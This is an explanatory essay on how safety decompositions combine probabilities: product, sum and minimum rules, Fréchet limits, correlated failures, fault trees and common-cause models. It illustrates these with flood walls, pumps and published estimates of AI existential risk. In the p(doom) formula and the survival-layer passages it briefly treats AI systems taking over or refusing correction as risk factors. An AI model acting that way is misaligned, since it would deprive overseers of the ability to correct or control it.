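# Products, minimums, sums and fault trees: what a safety decomposition assumes about independence and weakest links

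## What is a safety decomposition, and how can its parts be combined?

A safety decomposition splits a question about harm into smaller questions and combines their answers by a rule. The original question may be whether a spacecraft will lose its crew, or whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. Such events are rare or have never happened, so nobody can estimate their frequency by counting. The smaller questions are often easier to answer. A laboratory can test a valve ten thousand times, and an expert who cannot judge how a whole programme will turn out may still have a defensible opinion about one step of it.

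Decomposition also separates claims that people tend to run together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace a catastrophe through a sequence in which harmful effects appear in the world, spread widely, escape attempts to intervene, grow into a disaster for civilisation and then outlast the means of recovery. Each transition needs its own argument, and evidence for one does not automatically support the rest. They put no numbers on the sequence, and they warn that a universal multiplication of factors such as capability, autonomy and access would obscure differences between mechanisms. But most people who decompose a risk want a final number, which depends on the rule they use to combine the parts.

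### Events, AND and OR

An event is something that either happens or does not, such as a wall giving way in a storm. Its probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The word "risk" is used more loosely. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) points out that writers have used it to mean an unwanted event, the cause of one, and the probability of one.

Suppose that a town has three flood walls, A, B and C, and that in a severe storm each gives way one time in ten. How safe the town is depends on where the walls stand. If they stand one behind another, water reaches the town only when A AND B AND C fail. This is a redundant arrangement. Engineers also call it a parallel system, which, in the definition of the US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter, fails only when all of its components fail. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends the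 same idea for AI under its usual name, defence in depth: several layers of protection, so that one layer can stop what another lets through. If the walls instead stand side by side, as segments of a single line, the town floods when A OR B OR C fails. This is a series arrangement, in which every part must hold. (OR here includes the case where two or three segments fail together.)

To put a number on AND one needs conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. For any two events,

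P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and a third event adds a third factor, the probability of C given both A and B. Mathematicians call this the chain rule. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B given A) is just P(B). Only then does the product rule, which multiplies the separate probabilities, give the exact answer. For three independent walls, one behind another, it gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, one flood in a thousand severe storms. Real walls may not oblige. The collapse of A is a sign that the storm is an unusually bad one, and the chance that B then gives way could be 0.5 where it was 0.1 before.

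For OR the general formula, given with the others in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction is needed because the first two terms count a double failure twice. With three segments, it is quicker to start from the probability that the line holds. This requires all three segments to hold, which for independent segments has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the line fails with probability 0.271. The same walls let the water through 271 times as often when they stand in series.

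### Sums, minimums and fault trees

The sum rule leaves out the subtraction and adds the probabilities, giving 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. This is 0.029 above the exact figure because the rule counts a storm that breaks two or three segments once for each break. NASA calls the crudest use of the rule a "parts count". The analyst lists every component, assumes that any single failure brings the system down, and takes the sum of the failure probabilities as an upper bound on the probability of system failure. The bound is close when the probabilities are small. If each segment failed once in a thousand storms, the sum would be 0.003 and the exact value 0.002997. With ten segments that each fail one time in ten, the sum is 1, which would mean certain failure, while the exact value for independent segments is about 0.65.

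The minimum rule gives the whole the value of its lowest-valued part. Each segment has a 0.9 chance of holding, so under this rule the line also has a 0.9 chance of holding, and the chance of a flood is 0.1. This underestimates the chance of a flood if the three segments are independent. The result would be the same for thirty segments, because the rule ignores how many there are. The minimum is still a correct upper bound, since a line can never be more likely to hold than its weakest segment.

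Many real systems mix the two arrangements. For example, wall A might run the full length of the shore, with B and C side by side behind it as an inner line. The town then floods if A fails and either B or C, or both, fail. A fault tree is a diagram of this logic, with the harm, or "top event", at the top. Beneath it, an AND gate joins the failure of A to the output of an OR gate, which joins the failures of B and C. If the walls fail independently, the probability is 0.19 at the OR gate and 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019 at the AND gate.

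Adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic failures that together cause the top event, gives nearly the same figure. The sets here are {A, B} and {A, C}, each with probability 0.01, so the sum is 0.02. This is slightly too high, again because of double counting, this time of storms that break all three walls. NASA reports that fault tree software often uses this sum of products as its standard method, and advises a more accurate method when the sum exceeds 0.1.

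The right gate depends on which harm the analyst has in mind, not just on the hardware. NASA works through a system of two valves side by side in a pipe. The operation has two phases. In each phase at least one valve must open, and at the end of each phase both must be closed. The valves are redundant for opening, since either will do, but they are in series for closing, since one valve stuck open keeps the fluid running. Each valve fails to close with probability 0.0002 per phase, so adding over two valves and two phases gives 0.0008 for the system. Multiplying the valves' failure probabilities because they sit in parallel would miss almost all of that risk.

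### Steps to disaster and conditions for safety

Any statement about failure can be restated as one about success. "The town floods if any segment fails" is equivalent to "the town stays dry only if every segment holds". In its handbook, NASA calls these two views failure space and success space, and does the valve calculation in both. In success space, the operation can succeed in three ways, whose probabilities add up to 0.99919997. This equals 1 minus the failure probability of 0.0008, to within rounding. NASA prefers failure space because the calculation takes less work, and because people who would argue for a long time over whether an aircraft is a success will agree at once that a crash is a failure.

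A safety decomposition can start from disaster or from safety, and the result is the same if both versions contain the same parts and consistent probabilities. In the debate over AI the results often differ, because people who start from disaster list different parts from those who start from safety. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives the usual terms. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires several conditions to all hold, so its probability is at most that of the least likely condition. The entry's example is Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, which has six conditions that must all be true. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, so its probability is at least that of the most likely condition.

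Its disjunctive example comes from *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, in which the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), lists what has to go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The state of the world must allow someone to deploy such a system safely. Researchers must solve the technical problem of giving it acceptable goals. The organisation that builds it must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under pressure, and must not leak the technology. Each of these requirements includes several others, and Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90 per cent.

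In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of safety, any one of which is enough: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so they calculate the probability of destruction with the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these probabilities is 0.5, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent.

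In a decomposition like Soares's, where survival needs four successes, the same four even chances give a 6.25 per cent probability of survival and a 93.75 per cent probability of destruction. Someone who is unsure about every part and assigns each a probability of one half will therefore reach an optimistic or a pessimistic result depending only on how the parts are combined. It is also easy to lose track of which probability has been multiplied. Cappelen and colleagues compare an optimist who gives every layer a 90 per cent chance of working with a pessimist who gives each 10 per cent, and write that the optimist rates survival 6,561 times as likely. That figure is actually the ratio of their probabilities of destruction (0.6561 for the pessimist and 0.0001 for the optimist). Their probabilities of survival, 0.9999 for the optimist and 0.3439 for the pessimist, differ by a factor of about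 three.

The disagreement is over whether one success can make up for other failures. If a good enough technical solution would rescue a world with reckless laboratories and weak governments, the layers are redundant and the conjunctive model of disaster is the better one. If a single lapse in any of these places is fatal, they are in series. Soares grants that some of the requirements trade off in this way. He also accepts that they are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others, which makes survival likelier than the plain product would suggest. Neither concession changes his verdict, which rests on a low opinion of civilisation's competence. Discussants in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* wanted an estimate that balanced the two views, which is sensible for anyone unsure which arrangement is correct.

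Often it is a mixture. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) writes the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance of transformative AI and p₂ is the chance that it takes over. Doom then follows if the system is badly aligned with human interests (p₃), or if it is well aligned but does not accept correction (p₄, given good alignment). The probability of each route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The factor (1 − p₃) limits the second route to well-aligned systems, so the routes are mutually exclusive and adding their probabilities gives the exact total. With every value at one half, the total is 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.1875.

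A decomposition can also mix conjunctive and disjunctive risks over time. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* treats the danger from any one AGI project as conjunctive and fairly unlikely, and the danger from all projects over the years as disjunctive. If a project led to disaster only when three independent steps all occurred, each with a probability of 0.1, its risk would be 0.001. The probability that at least one of a thousand independent projects like it led to disaster would be about 0.63.

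### Probability, confidence and score

So far, the numbers in these rules have been probabilities of events in the world, so 0.9 means that the wall holds in nine storms out of ten. A number can also be a person's confidence that a claim is true. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of both. A safety system handles all 4,602 realistic test demands it receives. A system that failed once in a thousand demands would handle that many without failing only about one time in a hundred, and the standard calculation gives 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. The 99 per cent is how confident the testers can be that the system's failure probability is below that limit, provided that the tests resembled real use and no failure went unnoticed.

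Carrying 0.001 forward as though it were certain would be a mistake, because there is still a one in a hundred chance that the claim is false. In the worst case, a system for which it is false fails every time, so the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the claimed figure. Bishop and colleagues recount that when the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B was being licensed in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in a failure probability of 0.0001 for its protection software. A review found that 0.001 was enough for the plant's safety argument, and the regulators accepted this weaker claim, in which people could be more confident even though the software itself was no worse than before.

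Confidence is the usual measure of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, define confidence as a subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt as one minus confidence. They distinguish a probability inside a claim ("this fails less than once in a thousand demands") from an assessor's confidence in an unconditional claim ("this system is correct"). The arithmetic can be the same for both: three independent claims, each held with confidence 0.9, are all true with probability 0.729, which is also the probability that three independent flood walls in series all hold if each holds with probability 0.9. But a false claim about the walls' design is false in every storm, even though the walls themselves will hold in some storms and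 fail in others.

Scores on a rating scale may give only an order. NASA, for example, sorts faults into four categories of severity: I negligible, II marginal, III critical and IV catastrophic. Multiplying these numerals is meaningless, so two marginal faults don't amount to a catastrophic one just because two times two is four. Taking the worst score is legitimate because it uses only the order, but one has to know which end of the scale is worst. The most demanding level is A in the aircraft software standard DO-178C and 4 in IEC 61508, a standard for programmable electronics. IEC 61508 also attaches failure probabilities to its levels but, as Bishop and colleagues observe, gives no guidance on how confident anyone should be that a system has reached them. A part's score can also depend on the state of other parts. In NASA's scheme, losing one of two redundant pumps is marginal, but losing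 the same pump is critical if the other has already failed.

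## What does each way of combining assume about dependence?

Suppose walls A and B each give way in one severe storm out of ten. They may give way in the same storms, in entirely different ones, or sometimes together and sometimes separately, and we can't tell which from the two figures of 0.1 alone. Anyone who multiplies the figures, adds them or takes the minimum assumes an answer, often without noticing. A table of the possible outcomes for the two walls shows what each method assumes.

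### The limits for two events

Let a be the probability that A fails, b the probability that B fails, and x the probability that both fail in the same storm. Every storm belongs in one of four cells:

| | B fails | B holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | x | a − x | a |
| A holds | b − x | 1 − a − b + x | 1 − a |
| Total | b | 1 − b | 1 |

The separate probabilities fix the totals but not x. Once someone picks a value for x, subtraction fills in the other cells. The choice has limits, because no cell can hold a negative probability. The cell in which only A fails requires x to be at most a, and the cell in which only B fails requires it to be at most b. The cell in which both walls hold requires x to be at least a + b − 1. Since x cannot be negative either,

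max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

The probability that at least one wall fails is a + b − x, so it is largest when x is smallest:

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

These are called the Fréchet limits, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, although George Boole knew at least the limits for AND in 1854. Fréchet proved in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935) that they are the narrowest possible without information about the dependence. No narrower limits would work because any x between these fills the table with valid probabilities. For the two walls, the chance that both fail lies between 0 and 0.1, and the chance that at least one fails lies between 0.1 and 0.2.

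Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) illustrate the same point with two circles in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories. The circles have areas 0.29 and 0.22 and lie inside a square of area 1. Each circle's area is the probability of one event, and their overlap is the probability that both happen. Moving the smaller circle can change the overlap from 0, when the circles are apart, to 0.22, when the larger circle covers the smaller. The events are independent only when the overlap is exactly 0.29 × 0.22 = 0.0638.

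### The overlap behind each rule

Each simple rule corresponds to one amount of overlap between failures. The figures in brackets are for two walls that each fail one time in ten.

| How the failures overlap | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 (0) | a + b (0.2) |
| They are independent | ab (0.01) | a + b − ab (0.19) |
| One contains the other | min(a, b) (0.1) | max(a, b) (0.1) |

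The minimum is exact for AND only if one event contains the other, so that every storm that breaks the stronger wall also breaks the weaker. Ferson and colleagues call this perfect dependence, and it doesn't require one wall's collapse to cause the other's. The product is exact for AND only if wall B fails just as often in the storms that break wall A as in the storms that A survives. The plain sum is exact for OR only if no storm ever breaks both walls. That is impossible if each wall fails in six storms out of ten, because both must then fail in at least two of the ten.

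There can be physical reasons to expect any of these patterns. Ferson and colleagues observe that components often come from one vendor, share a history of inspection and repair, or face the same fire, and that their failures may then be closer to perfect dependence than to independence. Their opposite example is a pair of redundant safety systems in which the same one always starts first in response to a particular kind of demand. If use wears a system out, the two wear unevenly, and the probability that both fail together may be lower than the product of their individual failure probabilities. Independence is as specific a claim as the others and also needs a reason, such as separate suppliers, sites and power, though analysts tend to assume it when they have no information.

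Whether the minimum is cautious depends on how the walls are arranged. If one stands behind the other, a flood requires both to fail, and the minimum of their failure probabilities is the pessimistic limit, as if the weaker wall added no protection. If they stand side by side, the town stays dry only if both hold, and the minimum of their probabilities of holding, 0.9, is the highest possible chance of staying dry given those probabilities. An analyst who assesses a list of requirements by its weakest link is therefore using the optimistic limit. The pessimistic limit comes from adding up the failure probabilities.

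Positive dependence raises the chance that both walls fail and lowers the chance that at least one does. The product rule therefore underestimates the risk of failure when the walls are redundant and overestimates it when they are in series.

### More than two parts

The limits extend to any number of events by repetition. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* does this one event at a time: *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) starts from the fact that the probability of n events all happening is at least the probability of the first n − 1 all happening, plus the probability of the last, minus 1. Each further event can therefore lower the guaranteed minimum by at most its own probability of not happening. For events with probabilities a₁ to aₙ, the result is

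max(0, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ min(a₁, …, aₙ),

max(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ min(1, a₁ + … + aₙ).

The upper limit in the second line is Boole's inequality, which makes the sum rule safe to use without knowing anything about dependence. Assessors rely on the same inequality when they add their doubts about the parts of a safety case. With three walls in series, the chance of a flood lies between 0.1, given by the minimum rule, and 0.3, given by the sum rule. The product rule gives 0.271, which is close to the upper limit.

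With three walls one behind another, the chance of a flood lies between 0 and 0.1, and the range is the same with ten such walls. All ten might fail in the same storms, so someone who knows only how often each wall fails has no grounds to claim that ten walls protect better than one.

The limits also show how much correlation could matter to Soares's argument that ruin is likely. Four requirements with a 10 per cent chance each would all succeed with a probability of 0.01 per cent if they were independent, and 10 per cent if they were perfectly dependent. Correlation could make survival a thousand times as likely, but ruin would still be at least 90 per cent likely. If each requirement had a 50 per cent chance instead, perfect dependence would lower the probability of ruin from 93.75 to 50 per cent. Ruin stays more than 90 per cent likely under any possible correlation only if at least one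 requirement is less than 10 per cent likely.

Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, prove that the limits for n events cannot be narrowed if the events are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them can happen while the rest do not. The way events are defined sometimes rules out certain combinations, as with the two mutually exclusive routes in the formula for p(doom).

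Gilio and Sanfilippo also connect the limits to fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Its three standard ways of evaluating "A and B" are the minimum, the product, and the Łukasiewicz formula, max(0, a + b − 1). These match perfect dependence, independence and the least possible overlap, respectively, though a degree of truth is still not a probability. With three events, analysts can apply either the minimum or the product to every pair and to the triple without contradiction. Applying the Łukasiewicz formula throughout may be incoherent, meaning that someone who bet at those probabilities could be sure to lose. For example, if three events each have a probability of 0.5, the formula gives every pair a joint probability of 0. That would require the three probabilities to add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.5.

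Other fuzzy conjunctions fail even for two events. Ferson and colleagues warn against the "drastic intersection", which gives 0 unless one of the inputs is 1. If two walls each hold with probability 0.9, it gives a probability of 0 that both hold, but the actual probability must be at least 0.8.

### Multiplying with and without conditions

The chain rule also multiplies, but it uses the probability of each failure given the earlier ones, so it holds however the events are related and in any order. If half the storms that break wall A also break B, and eight in ten of the storms that break both also break C, then all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. The product of the separate probabilities is 0.001, a fortieth of that.

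The same conditions help walls that stand in series. If B fails in half of the storms that break A, those storms account for 0.05 of B's total failure probability of 0.1. The other 0.05 comes from the 90% of storms that A survives, so B fails in those storms with probability 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. A line made of A and B holds only if both walls hold, which has probability 0.9 × 0.944 = 0.85. The chance of a flood is therefore 0.15, compared with 0.19 if the walls failed independently.

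A product of conditional probabilities looks the same as a product of separate ones, so a reader has to check which kind is being multiplied. In Cappelen and colleagues' four layers of safety, each 0.5 is the probability that a layer fails given that the earlier layers have failed, so the chance that all four fail is exactly 6.25 per cent. If 0.5 were each layer's separate probability of failure, that chance could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent, depending on how the failures are related.

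The chain rule handles dependence through conditional estimates, which are harder to make than separate ones. An expert has to imagine that A and B have already failed and then judge how likely C is to fail. Conditional and separate estimates can also contradict each other, which takes only a minute to check. The table of four cells implies that P(B given A) can never exceed b/a. For example, an expert might believe that A fails in one storm out of ten, that B fails in one out of fifty, and that B fails in half the storms that break A. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the first and third imply that B fails in at least one storm out of twenty.

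A single chain of n failures needs only n numbers, but a complete account of which parts fail together needs 7 numbers for three parts and 1,023 for ten. Ferson and colleagues therefore doubt that conditioning is practical for large assessments, unless most of the parts are independent or become independent once the analyst accounts for a few shared conditions.

### What a small correlation does

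For two events, one extra number is enough to describe the dependence. Score each wall 1 in a storm that breaks it and 0 in a storm that it survives, and take the ordinary correlation coefficient, r, between the two columns of scores. The average score for A is a, its variance is a(1 − a), and the covariance of the two columns is P(A and B) − ab. Rearranging the definition of the correlation gives

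P(A and B) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Suppose that two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred and that r is 0.1, a correlation many people would dismiss as weak. The square root is 0.0099, so the chance that both fail is 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109, almost eleven times the product. The chance that at least one fails is 0.02 − 0.00109 = 0.01891, about 5 per cent less than the 0.0199 that independence implies. The table repeats the calculation with the same correlation and other failure probabilities.

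| Each fails with probability | Both fail, r = 0 | Both fail, r = 0.1 | At least one fails, r = 0 | At least one fails, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.181 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00109 | 0.0199 | 0.01891 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001009 | 0.001999 | 0.0018991 |

In each row, correlation raises the chance of a joint failure and lowers the chance of at least one failure by the same amount. That amount is small relative to a + b but can be many times larger than ab. The product therefore underestimates the chance of a joint failure, by a factor of 1.1 in the first row and about 100 in the last, and the relative error grows as the safeguards become more reliable. If engineers make each safeguard ten times as reliable without reducing the correlation, a joint failure becomes only about ten times less likely, compared with a hundred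 times under the product rule.

The asymmetry arises because failures are rare. When failures are likely, correlation instead has the larger proportional effect on the chance that everything succeeds. If two requirements each fail nine times in ten, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance that both fail by about 1 per cent, from 0.81 to 0.819, but nearly doubles the chance that both succeed, from 0.01 to 0.019.

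Ferson and colleagues trace the argument for neglecting small correlations to a 1992 paper, in which Smith and colleagues suggested that such correlations could be "safely ignored" when estimating the average of a sum. The advice is sound for sums like the number of failures between two safeguards, which averages a + b whatever the correlation. But people build redundant systems to prevent the rare occasion when everything fails at once, and the average doesn't measure how likely that is. Ferson and colleagues complain that risk analysts have stretched the advice well beyond its original use.

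The size of r is a poor guide to the strength of the dependence. For events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, r can only lie between −0.339 and 0.831, and putting −1 into the formula gives a probability of −0.124. The range can be very narrow when the events are rare and unequally likely. If one safeguard fails one time in a hundred and the other one time in ten thousand, r can be at most about 0.0995, and at that maximum the better safeguard never fails unless the worse one does.

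Correlation can also be defined in different ways. Ferson and colleagues describe another measure, based on a family of formulas due to the mathematician M. J. Frank, that can take any value from −1 to 1. For events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint probability of 0.101 by the formula above and 0.0695 by Frank's. Anyone who reports a correlation between failures should therefore say which kind it is, or report the probability that both fail.

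If the parts are quantities, such as loads or temperatures, no single number is enough to describe how they depend on each other. Zero correlation means that two events are independent, but not necessarily that two quantities are. Ferson and colleagues take two uncorrelated quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. Depending on how the two are related, the chance that their sum is below 14 can be zero or as high as 40 per cent.

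### One unknown overlap in a larger system

An example from Ferson and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on one AND. A pump fills a tank with compressed air. A pressure switch should stop the motor when the tank is full, and if the switch fails, a timer should shut the system down after 60 seconds. The tank ruptures if the tank itself is faulty (probability 0.000005 each time the system runs), if the relay that powers the motor fails (0.00003), or if the pressure switch (0.0001) and some part of the backup shutdown both fail. The backup has three parts, with failure probabilities of 0.00003, 0.00003 and 0.0001.

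If all failures are independent, the pressure switch and the backup fail together with probability 0.0001 × 0.00016, or 0.000000016. This is negligible, and the total probability is about 0.000035. But the two might share a cause of failure. When Ferson and colleagues allow any dependence between them, the total can be as high as 0.000135, nearly four times the first estimate. Dropping every other assumption of independence hardly raises this upper limit, because the other failures combine through OR.

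They also try a correlation of 0.15 between the pressure switch and the backup, using Frank's measure, and the total stays at about 0.000035. They conclude that the independence assumptions have a rather small effect on this calculation. That conclusion depends on their choice of measure. For events this rare, a Frank correlation of 0.15 raises the chance of a joint failure by only about an eighth. With r = 0.15 in the ordinary formula, a joint failure is more than a thousand times as likely as under independence, and the total rises to about 0.000052.

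If an analyst knows that failures are positively dependent but not how strongly, the chance of a joint failure lies between the product and the minimum of their probabilities. The Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of accident risks at nuclear power plants, used this range for linked failures, according to *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981). For rare events, the range is wide. If two positively dependent failures have probabilities of 0.003 and 0.005, the chance that both happen is between 0.000015 and 0.003, a two-hundredfold range.

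Ferson and colleagues recommend that analysts start with no assumption about dependence and narrow the range as evidence comes in. The range may be too wide to guide a decision. Williamson, whom they quote, concedes that the limits "can rapidly become quite loose", but takes this as a warning against assuming independence just to get a single number. Starting without an assumption seems right for the AND gates that dominate a result, because the analyst can use the width of the range to decide which pair of failures to study. It would waste effort for an OR of a few rare failures, since the sum of their probabilities never understates the chance of failure and cannot be far off.

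The same approach works when the parts are uncertain quantities. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, divides the range of each quantity into slices, which produces a larger version of the four-cell table. With the totals fixed, a computer searches for the ways of filling the cells that give the lowest and highest risk. In the worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence produced a narrower range of plausible outcomes.

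### Independent in pairs, dependent together

An engineer who wants to justify the product rule for three walls might check them two at a time. This is not enough. Imagine a record of 1,000 severe storms:

- in 10 storms, all three walls fail
- in 90 storms, only A fails
- in 90 storms, only B fails
- in 90 storms, only C fails
- in 720 storms, no wall fails

Each wall fails in 100 storms, or one in ten. Any two walls fail together in 10 storms, or one in a hundred, as independence requires. But all three also fail together in 10 storms, ten times as often as the product rule predicts. This could happen if the walls shared a load that any two of them could carry but one alone could not. Wall C is no more likely to fail when A has failed, but it is certain to fail when A and B have both failed.

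If the three walls were in series, so that the system failed whenever any one of them did, the same dependence would hardly matter. At least one wall fails in 280 of the 1,000 storms, compared with 271 if the walls failed independently.

Three events are jointly independent only if the product rule holds for each of the three pairs and for the triple. For ten events there are 1,013 such conditions, and only 45 of them concern pairs. Even the evidence about pairs may be incomplete, because independence in some pairs does not imply independence in the others. If A is independent of B, and B is independent of C, A and C may still always fail together. Ferson and colleagues report having seen the independence of A and C wrongly inferred from the other two pairs in actual risk assessments.

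## How do fault trees combine failures and allow for shared causes?

Most engineered systems have too many parts to list every joint outcome in a table. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures make the system fail, so the analyst needs to consider dependence only within those combinations. It can still give a badly wrong answer if one failure, or one cause of failure, affects several branches of the tree.

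### From gates to cut sets

Suppose the town behind the flood walls has a pumping station with two lines, either of which can clear the water alone. Each line has a pump, a valve and its own electrical supply. When the operators switch the station on, each pump fails with probability 0.001, each valve with probability 0.002 and each supply with probability 0.001. The station fails only if both lines fail, so the top event, station failure, sits above an AND gate. That gate has two OR gates beneath it, one per line, because a line fails if its pump, valve or supply fails.

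An analyst can calculate the probabilities in this tree gate by gate from the bottom. Each OR gate gives about 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.004. If the six basic failures are independent, the AND gate gives 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.000016.

Now suppose that the builder connects both lines to one supply. Each line still fails with probability 0.004, so the same calculation gives 0.000016. But the station now fails whenever the supply does, so its probability of failure is at least 0.001. Multiplying the two lines' probabilities at the AND gate is wrong here because it treats the lines as independent, although the supply failure is a basic event under both.

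Minimal cut sets avoid the error. Let P, V and E stand for the failure of a pump, a valve and the supply. The station fails when

(P₁ or V₁ or E) and (P₂ or V₂ or E).

Multiplying this out gives nine combinations. One of them is "E and E", which is simply E. Four others pair E with a pump or a valve, and the analyst can delete these because E is enough by itself. Five minimal cut sets remain:

| Minimal cut set | Probability |
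|---|---|
| {E} | 0.001 |
| {P₁, P₂} | 0.000001 |
| {P₁, V₂} | 0.000002 |
| {V₁, P₂} | 0.000002 |
| {V₁, V₂} | 0.000004 |

The total is 0.001009, which is 63 times the gate-by-gate figure.

The chain rule gives the same answer. The supply fails with probability 0.001, and the station always fails when the supply does. If the supply works, which has probability 0.999, the lines fail independently with probability 0.003 each. The total probability of station failure is therefore 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000009, or about 0.001009. This calculation is quick for one shared event, but each additional shared event doubles the number of cases, so ten shared events would require 1,024.

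### Adding across cut sets, multiplying within them

Double counting adds only about 0.00000002 to the pumping station's total, but the error grows as the failure probabilities rise. If an earthquake broke each of the five parts with probability 0.3, the sum would be 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.66, while the exact probability for independent failures would be 0.48. A tighter approximation multiplies together the probabilities that each cut set does not occur and subtracts the product from 1, giving 0.52.

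Adding the cut sets' probabilities is therefore a fair approximation when their sum is small. By Boole's inequality, any error overstates the probability of the top event, however the cut sets depend on each other. Multiplying the failure probabilities within a cut set can err in either direction. The pair {P₁, P₂} has a probability of 0.000001 if the pumps fail independently, but the Fréchet limits allow anything from 0 to 0.001.

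### Causes that are hard to draw

The electrical supply is a physical part, so an engineer can put it in the tree. Other shared causes are harder to include, such as a manufacturer's design flaw or a mistake in a maintenance manual. Samanta and Mitra describe reactors where operators test three pumps every month in one procedure and may mistakenly leave the discharge valves closed after each test. In the Reactor Safety Study's analysis, a very small coolant leak combined with this error leads to a core melt with probability 1 unless the operators intervene.

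Such errors also carry over in only one direction, from earlier actions to later ones. An operator who makes a mistake at the first pump may repeat it at the second and third, but a mistake at the third comes too late to affect the others. A hardware failure, by contrast, could spread from any one of the three pumps to the rest.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) recommends drawing specific shared causes in the fault tree wherever possible. At the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, analysts found that steam could disable all three pumps of a backup water system, and they added this mechanism to the tree. A statistical model then covers the shared causes that aren't drawn. Analysts have to keep track of which causes are in the tree and which are in the model, or they will count some twice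 and omit others.

### The geometric mean of 1975

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated most linked failures without any data on how often they occurred. As Samanta and Mitra explain, its analysts assumed a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, over the range from the product to the minimum, and took its median. This is the geometric mean of the two ends. For two components that each fail with probability Q,

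P(both fail) = √(Q² × Q) = Q^1.5.

If Q is 0.001, the result is about 0.000032, which is 32 times the product and a thirty-second of the minimum.

Lewis and colleagues later reviewed the study and called its choice of the geometric mean arbitrary. Dividing the formula by Q shows that it assumes the second component fails with probability √Q once the first has failed. That is 0.1 for components that fail one time in a hundred, but only 0.01 for components that fail one time in ten thousand. The formula therefore makes dependence weaker as components become more reliable. There is no general reason for this, since a mistake in a manual can disable reliable pumps as easily as unreliable ones. Samanta and Mitra similarly object that the lower end of the range is often absurdly low, which pulls the estimate down. With four components and Q = 0.001, the lower end is one in a trillion and the geometric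 mean is about 0.00000003.

They also quote a milder remark from the Lewis review, that "most models will not give wildly different answers". They test this by trying several distributions over the same range, with its ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles. A normal distribution puts the median halfway between the ends. For two components with Q = 0.001, that median is about 0.0005, or 16 times the geometric mean of the ends. Without data to justify one distribution over another, the estimate depends heavily on which one is chosen.

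### The beta factor

A simpler model uses one number that analysts can estimate from records. This number, the beta factor β, is the fraction of a component's failures whose causes also disable its duplicates. A pump's total failure probability Q is then the sum of (1 − β)Q for failures of its own and βQ for shared failures. In *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, Kelly and Hemphill (1988) credit the model to Fleming in 1975.

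In the fault tree, an OR gate replaces each pump's failure. Beneath the gate are the pump's own failure and a common-cause event C, which is the same event for both pumps. C appears in two branches, just as the electrical supply does, and the cut sets deal with it in the same way. The pair of pumps fails through {C} or through two separate failures:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 0.0001. The product rule gives 0.000001, so a shared cause behind one failure in ten makes a joint failure about a hundred times as likely. A correlation of r = 0.1 between the failures gives almost the same result, because β and r are nearly equal for rare failures of identical components.

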